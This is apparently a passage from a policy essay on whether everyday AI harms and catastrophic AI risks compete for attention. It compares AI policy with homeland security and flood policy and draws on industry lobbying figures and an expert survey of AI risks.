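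Unlike terrorism and floods, AI also offers the prospect of economic growth. In the committee reports, parliamentary speeches and summits, growth competed for attention with both everyday harms and catastrophic risk, and often got more of it. The emergency-management record contains little evidence about this kind of competition, so it is less reassuring to people worried about catastrophic risk than it would otherwise be, and no more reassuring to people worried about bias.

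AI policy mostly involves making rules and assigning staff, whereas homeland security policy distributed grants. Rules compete less directly than grants do, as California and New York found, so everyday harms and catastrophic risks should crowd each other out less in AI policy. But they can still compete for staff. A testing institute with 20 biologists cannot assign all of them to weapons risks and also lend ten to a study of chatbots and teenagers.

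The lack of grants also favours everyday harms in the long run. The terrorism programmes lasted partly because every state got a share of the money. A rule that makes an AI company test for biological weapons gives states no money, so it will have few defenders outside the safety movement once attention fades, while parents will still care about chatbots.

The role of companies is the hardest difference to judge. AI companies make the technology that worries people, supply much of the expertise about it, and try to influence the rules, whereas the firms that sold chemical suits in 2001 had not created the threat of chemical attack. AI companies' safety work leans toward catastrophic misuse. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025 and found that attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear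 threats had grown over the last two years, while addiction and the loss of human skills got very little. A government that relies on the companies' tests will probably learn more about weapons than about loneliness among teenagers, which makes everyday harms less likely to crowd out catastrophic risk.

The AI industry often funds opposition to rules of any kind. Gage reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants one federal law to override state ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Yet OpenAI has long said that its products could threaten human existence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that such warnings are sincere, because company leaders were giving them before they had companies. They may well be, but leaders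 can sincerely warn about AI and still oppose a particular law.

By Gage's figures, groups aligned with AI safety or with populist anger at AI companies outspent the industry's side in the midterms, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes industry figures promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI, but acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Because both sides have rich sponsors, the priority could change faster than it did in emergency management, though it is hard to say in which direction.

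Some policies address both kinds of risk, which should reduce crowding out in either direction. A rule that protects employees who report dangers could help expose a weapons risk or a chatbot that harms children. Temporary bans on data centres are a less obvious example. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that they could affect about 45 percent of the capacity that companies plan to add in the United States. Voters who want lower electricity bills might then slow the development of advanced AI more than a disclosure law does. But a ban does not require testing models for dangerous abilities, and companies could build data centres elsewhere.

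The line between everyday and catastrophic harm is also less clear for AI than it was for floods and terrorism. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Even assuming governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment within five years at more than 10 percent. The definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so AI would reach the financial threshold if it cost 100 million workers $1,000 each. A committee that spent a year on unemployment could therefore say it was working on catastrophic risk, though few people worried about human extinction would agree.
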